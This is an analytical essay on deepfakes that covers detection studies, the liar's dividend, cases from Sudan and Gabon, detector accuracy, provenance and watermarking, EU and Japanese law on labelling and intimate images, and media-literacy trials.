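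Viewers have had the most trouble spotting videos generated entirely by AI. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent generators to make 2,420 artificial counterparts. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. On two other recent collections, made up largely of face swaps and fake speech, they identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and about the same share of the real videos as in *DF26*.

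Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study had some ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real clips. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too. They were, however, biased towards believing what they saw. Shykula and colleagues are too gloomy when they describe 52.6% as near chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

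These clips were silent and lasted five seconds, and the researchers had rejected any with captions or logos. Outside the laboratory, videos usually have sound, and people often know who posted them and what others say about them. This information can help, but a forger can fake it too, as the maker of the Kishida video did with his "Breaking News" caption. People outside the laboratory are also at a disadvantage because nobody has told them to look for fakes.

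Better detection would help against fraud and political deception, but it would do much less for the people in the Akita suspect's images, because his paying subscribers presumably knew the images were fake.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about recordings can also protect people who did what a recording shows. In a 2024 comment for Keio University's law journal, Sasahara imagines a point at which nobody can tell false information from true information. Calling information true and calling it false would then be equally meaningless, and people would do better by lying. This is the "liar's dividend", a term that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used in 2019. Sasahara cites his own book for the description of deepfakes just before this passage, but not for the argument.

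Taken literally, the argument goes too far. If no one can authenticate a recording of a minister taking a bribe, the recording loses its value as evidence. That does not change whether the minister took the bribe, and witnesses, bank records and the publisher's reputation would still count for something. A liar also does not need perfect fakes, only a public that has heard fakes exist and is willing to give the liar the benefit of the doubt.

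Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, showed some participants a video of the remark and gave others the same words as text. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written for the experiment, dismissing the story as false or the video as a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

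Against written reports, both versions raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the conventions of political psychology. In the 2021 experiment, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. False claims of misinformation also helped politicians more than apologizing did.

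The same lie mostly failed against video, with no significant benefit in three of the four comparisons. The exception was in November 2022, when the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021, which might have made the excuse more believable. Another possible explanation is that the survey took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was strong. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

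Sasahara's argument would lead one to expect nearly the reverse. The dividend was largest for written stories, where a liar doesn't need deepfake technology, and smallest for video, where the technology is supposed to create the doubt. The researchers worded the denials slightly differently, so the comparison is imperfect. More importantly, they ran both video experiments years before the generators that Shykula and colleagues tested appeared. Viewers who can no longer identify half of all generated clips may find "it's a deepfake" a more believable excuse than viewers did in 2022, so the video experiments most need repeating.

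Schiff and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on whether a fake video changes people's minds more than the same lie in writing, because the scandals they used were genuine. Still, denials failed against video, which suggests that people treat it as stronger evidence than text. This fits Sasahara's remark about the Kishida clip. Victims of convincing fakes may therefore find that a truthful denial fails too. A direct test would be to show one group a fabricated video and another its transcript, then compare what each group believed afterwards. The detection experiments do not test this, because recognising a fake is different from being influenced by it.

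### Real and supposed deepfakes in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compared public reactions during Sudan's civil war to a fake recording and to a genuine recording that a politician called fake. This is a rougher test, but it involves real events with real consequences.

A news presenter posted the fake on X in March 2024. It used a cloned voice of the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who appeared to be discussing an attack on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments that Mohamed analysed, 87 expressed distrust and 10 expressed trust. However, most of the sceptics had not detected that the recording was fake. Of the reasons for distrust that Mohamed recorded, 37% were about the person who had posted it and only about 10% were about AI. Some commenters believed the recording was genuine and defended what al-Burhan appeared to say.

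The genuine recording was a leaked conversation involving the politician Mubarak Ardol, who said in July 2023 that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments, 96 expressed distrust and only two accepted his claim. Many people argued that software could not have imitated the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as voice cloning improves.

The most-liked comments under a post are not a sample of the Sudanese public, and people don't comment only to say what they believe. Mohamed's third example avoids this weakness because it uses a survey. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that the rival commander, known as Hemedti, was dead, and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour. Among the 378 who had seen a video of him after hearing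 the rumour, 52.6% believed the video was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

Ardol's excuse protected only him, and hardly anyone wanted to believe it. But many people wanted Hemedti dead, and a third of survey respondents had felt happy at the news. The two cases suggest that calling something a deepfake works best when it gives people a reason to believe what they already prefer. An echo chamber could strengthen this effect by hiding rebuttals, though Mohamed did not test that.

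### Has political harm been overstated?

Some political scientists think that fake news has modest effects, for reasons that also apply to deepfakes. As Schiff and colleagues summarise this view, false stories make up a small part of what most people read and watch, and mainly reach committed partisans. Readers also make some allowance for biased sources, and each message competes with many others. Mohamed found that AI-generated falsehoods were still rare in Sudan, even though a war gave both sides strong reasons to use deepfakes. Most disinformation there consisted of false text or genuine material taken out of context.

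Forgers often don't need AI. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. Ajder and colleagues reported that the video had more than 6.3 million views on Twitter by the end of July, nearly three times what the Kishida clip drew in its first day. If crude editing works this well, more realistic forgeries may not be much more effective.

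Counting deepfakes, or the people they persuade, arguably misses much of the damage. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address for 2019. He looked strange in it, and critics called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. The government said Bongo had suffered a stroke, and forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in the video, so a count of deepfakes would not include this case.

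Actual fakes can also do harm without changing anyone's opinions. In January 2024 a fake voicemail from Joe Biden went to 25,000 mobile phones in New Hampshire and urged people not to vote in the primary. Such a message can do harm just by keeping some voters at home. In Sudan, a member of the public made a fake recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians. It had been declared AI-generated, but others later shared it as genuine, and national television promoted it.

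The evidence for the reply is still mostly anecdotal. Soldiers in an unstable country might have attempted a coup even without the video. Hemedti's enemies also explained his appearances with stories of a twin or a humanoid robot, so "deepfake" was just one of several excuses. Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media after a false claim of misinformation, but their participants saw only one or two such claims in a survey, so the study cannot show how years of hearing them would affect trust.

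## Tests of detection, labelling, law and education

Sasahara ended his 2024 comment in Keio University's law journal by calling for four remedies for AI-made falsehoods: technology that guarantees the authenticity of digital content, software that detects fakes, stronger media literacy education, and laws suited to the present. He did not cite his 2023 book for any of them, so the comment is not evidence that the book proposes the same four.

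### Detection software

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from videos labelled as real or fake. The network gives each new clip a score, and the operator decides how high a score counts as fake. In 2021 Echizen's institute, the National Institute of Informatics, announced SYNTHETIQ VISION, a detector for fake faces. A user uploads a video and gets it back with a verdict.

Echizen's national project, CREST FakeMedia, covered convincing fakes of real people, media edited for propaganda, and inputs designed to make AI systems misinterpret them.

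A detector may learn any difference between the real and fake videos in its training set, such as quirks of one generator or one film studio, and will then score well on similar videos and poorly on others. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in performance. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious in 2024 on X or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Analysts labelled each item by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation.

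The main measure was the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for three open-source detectors of each kind:

| | Earlier test sets | Fakes collected online |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

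The paper's abstract describes these as falls of 50%, 48% and 45%, although the individual video scores give a fall of 41%. The percentages understate the result, because a detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1.00 to 0.50, is no better than chance.

Commercial detectors did better, with the best correctly classifying 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. None reached 90%, the minimum accuracy Chandra and colleagues expected of a trained analyst. However, analysts can search for the original footage, while the software analyses only the file.

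Retraining helped considerably with video and audio. After training on 60% of the new collection, the best open-source video detector classified 75% of the remaining videos correctly, close to the commercial result. This suggests that much of what the companies sell is up-to-date training data. Even after retraining, accuracy on audio was 18 percentage points lower when music played in the background, so a forger could make a cloned voice harder to detect by adding music.

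These tests were harder than everyday use, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews later tests and finds the same gap. In one of them, leading detectors did little better than chance on images chosen because they had fooled people.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about one in six of its 590 alarms is correct.

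By the same arithmetic, the published accuracy, precision and catch rate of the best commercial detectors imply that the video detector wrongly flagged about 21% of real clips and the image detector about 1% of real images.

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real items flagged, of 9,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Best commercial, video | 77 | about 2,100 | about 4% |
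| Best commercial, images | 71 | about 110 | about 40% |

The image detector misses the most fakes, but its alarms are the most reliable because it rarely flags a real picture as fake. The video figure probably understates how well the detector would work on a platform, where ordinary clips would be easier to judge than those in the test.

The example detector's alarms are more reliable when a journalist checks only suspicious clips. If half of those clips are fake, 95% of the alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore more useful for helping people investigate than for removing posts automatically.

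### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record lets an honest maker prove where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes the main technical standard. For a photograph, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The camera puts the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.
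2. The camera writes a record containing the hash and details such as the time and the device.
3. The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number that it stores. It attaches a certificate in which a trusted organisation vouches for the matching public key.
4. The reader's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to check the signature.

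The camera computes the hash h = H(x) of the image x and signs h together with the other details, m. A reader's copy, x′, passes only if H(x′) = h and the signature matches h and m. A forger who alters a politician's mouth changes the hash, so the first check fails. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, the signature no longer matches. An honest editor who crops the picture adds a new signed entry describing the change.

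The forger's easiest option is to delete the record. Screenshots don't carry one, and many websites strip it when they compress an upload. Most genuine pictures online have no record either, so a missing record proves almost nothing. A valid record doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a fake on a screen.

A watermark is harder to strip because it is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret pattern w that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, and adds a faint copy of it to the picture:

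y = x + α·w

The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel of y, multiplies the result by the matching value of w, and averages the products. Suppose the picture has 250,000 pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50, and α is one step of brightness, too faint to see. An unmarked picture typically gives a result within 50/√250,000, or 0.1, of zero, while a marked picture gives about 1, ten times the usual variation.

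If someone crops the picture to 2,500 pixels, the variation rises to 50/√2,500, or 1. This is as large as the mark, so the detector can no longer find the mark reliably. Current watermarks use neural networks and survive cropping and compression much better. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) that adding noise to a marked picture and then removing the noise with a diffusion model can erase an invisible mark while leaving the picture looking much the same.

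Neither method works if the maker refuses to take part. Someone running free software at home can leave out the watermark, as the man arrested in Akita in 2025 could have done.

### The European labelling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, makes marking and labelling compulsory. Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that companies providing generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Those who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them.

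The Act's definition of a deepfake lies between Sasahara's broad and narrow ones. The content must resemble a real person, object, place or event and look authentic, but its maker need not intend to deceive. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, noted that the Commission's draft guidelines made this explicit.

Broadcasters objected that the definition was too wide. In a June 2026 letter, described in EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), they warned that it would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. If a news programme must carry the same label as a forgery, viewers may learn to ignore the label or distrust the news. But a rule based on intent would be easy to evade; the maker of the Kishida video, for example, could have claimed it was satire.

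The Act would probably not have made him label it, however, because its disclosure duty excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may partly fill this gap. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes* that this law requires the largest platforms to mark deepfakes they distribute. A platform has to find deepfakes before it can mark them, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

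Other critics doubted the marking would work in practice. Experts quoted by Euronews in *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) found sensible answers in the EU's code of practice on marking, but also a structural shortcoming. It argued that scams, disinformation and content moderation each raise different problems for detecting synthetic content.

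The Commission defends the rules by saying they should reduce deception and manipulation. Kovalchuk accepts that they can improve transparency and accountability but thinks they cannot deal with the wider threats to European democracies by themselves. That assessment is fair, because the rules mainly bind companies willing to obey them. They can still make ordinary AI pictures easier to recognise, even if determined forgers ignore them.

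The EU has since gone beyond labels for sexual deepfakes. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that allow people to generate intimate images without consent, as Martínez Collado (2026) reported in *La UE amplía la lucha contra los 'deepfake' sexuales*. A ban suits this abuse better than a label, because labelling the image as fake would not help the victim. But the ban cannot remove software that people have already downloaded.

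### Ueda's argument about Japanese criminal law

Japan has two laws on intimate images, and Ueda argues that neither protects a person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. The first, a 2014 law on revenge pornography, punishes people who publish private sexual images, which it defines as images made by photographing a person's body. A face swap shows someone else's body, so the victim is not legally the subject of the image. The performer whose body appears usually has no claim either, because she agreed to the original film's release.

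The second law, in force since July 2023, punishes secret or non-consensual filming of sexual body parts and acts, and sharing the results. It too requires a recording of a real body. Both laws are based on the assumption that the harm lies in strangers seeing someone's actual body. Ueda thinks this overlooks that a deepfake attaches a sexual image to a person who never chose it.

The remaining option is defamation, which Tokyo courts applied to sexual deepfakes in 2020 and 2021. They reasoned that such a video presents it as fact that the victim appeared in pornography, which lowers her reputation. Ueda objects that a crude fake may escape the charge, because viewers can see that it is false and so it presents nothing as fact. Ueda also argues that the reasoning treats appearing in pornography as shameful for a woman, and so risks reinforcing the prejudice that makes the images hurtful.

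If defamation depends on viewers taking the video for fact, a maker who adds a clear "AI-generated" label may have a better defence. A labelling rule meant to prevent deception could then weaken the main criminal charge available to the victim. Prosecutors might still charge the maker with insult, which does not require a statement of fact, or with distributing obscene material, though that offence protects public morals rather than the woman whose face the maker used.

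Children have only slightly better protection. Japan's child pornography law covers more than photographs, but the image must show the body of a real child. A picture that puts a schoolgirl's face on an adult's body, or on a body generated by software, may therefore fall outside it. Ueda is wary of widening the law to cover any realistic image. Such a rule might extend to manga and animation, and courts would have to decide the age of people who do not exist.

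*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares several deepfake offences in other countries. In 2025, England and Wales made it a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In South Korea, making a sexual deepfake is punishable by up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one by up to three. The Korean offence of watching also covers subscribers, whom no law against deception would cover. Offences based on consent come close to what Ueda wants, because they do not depend on how realistic the image is or whether it harms the victim's reputation.

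### What Japan has enacted and proposed

In May 2025, while parliament was considering Japan's AI law, a member asked whether it would help prevent AI-made child pornography and intimate images. According to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, a website that indexes parliamentary debates, the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that the government would first use the existing criminal, child pornography and revenge pornography laws. In cases those laws could not deal with, it could investigate under the AI law and offer guidance. If Ueda is right that the revenge pornography law does not cover face swaps, such cases are common.

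On 13 July 2026, parliament enacted amendments requiring anyone who distributes AI-made or AI-altered images or video online as election campaign material to label them. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs' summary, the law exempts trivial edits and drawings that nobody would mistake for real footage. The duty begins on 1 March 2027, before the local elections expected that April. According to the ministry's fuller outline, it also applies to material against a candidate, but only from the official start of the campaign to polling day. The law would not have covered the Kishida video, which circulated outside a campaign, and it seems not to cover voice recordings without pictures.

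The amendments also require large platforms to reduce the harm that false information does to elections and to report each year on their efforts. Platforms choose their own measures and face no penalties, and some members of parliament doubted that this would work, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026). Ichiro Aisawa, one of the sponsors, replied that public opinion and users' choice of platform would put pressure on the companies. That pressure depends on users being able to leave, which is hard when their friends and audience are all on the same service.

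Fraud has received more urgent attention. In its proposal on deepfake scam adverts, *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言*, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (2026) cited police figures showing that investment fraud conducted through social media caused losses of 127.5 billion yen across 9,538 cases in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Not all of these cases involved deepfakes. In July the cabinet approved a digital policy plan under which ministries would press large platforms to verify advertisers' identities, for example with the national identity card, and to handle removal requests properly. The plan left legislation for later, if needed.

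Identity checks have an advantage over detection here because a platform that knows who paid for an advert does not need to decide whether the celebrity's face in it is fake. However, a fraudster may still borrow or buy someone else's identity.

Separately, Japan's Justice Ministry set up a civil-law panel in April 2026 to clarify when people who copy a voice or likeness with AI are liable, as Sekiguchi (2026) reported in *Japan's justice ministry sets civil-law panel on AI-era voice, portrait rights*. By July, the panel's draft guidelines described voices as legally protected, according to Asia News Network's *Japan ministry panel says voices 'legally protected' from AI-assisted misuse* (2026). This could help actors and singers, though victims have to identify who made the copy before they can sue.

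Japan's AI law may soon become stricter. *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November 2026 to give the state more authority and introduce penalties, though the bill is still a draft. As of early December, Japan had a labelling duty for elections that had not yet begun and several plans against fraud, but the gap that Ueda described in 2024 had no comparable remedy.

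### Literacy training

*A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known trial of media literacy training. The researchers randomly assigned people to see or not see a short list of tips like those Facebook had shown users in 14 countries, and then asked them how accurate various headlines were.

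The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. In the United States, some of the benefit remained several weeks later. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media.

The tips also lowered belief in the mainstream headlines. Discernment still improved because belief in the false headlines fell by more, but the side effect matters when most stories are true. Suppose training cuts the share of false stories that people believe from 40% to 30%, and the share of true stories from 70% to 67%. The gap between the two widens from 30 points to 37. But if 1% of 10,000 stories are false, a typical reader now believes 10 fewer false stories and 297 fewer true ones. The trade may still be worthwhile if the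 false stories are dangerous and the reader's doubts about the true ones are mild.

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before they watched political videos. The warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. This distrust would help a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. A trial should therefore include genuine material and report the results for it separately, because students who learn to call everything fake will also identify every fake.

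Practice in spotting fakes would not help readers with true facts presented misleadingly. In his Keio comment, Sasahara cites research on American vaccine news by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They estimated that misleading stories, such as one about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, had more potential influence than false ones. A detector would pass a real photo of the doctor, and the photo's provenance record could be valid. To judge the story, readers would need to learn some statistics, such as how many people die in any two weeks without a vaccine.
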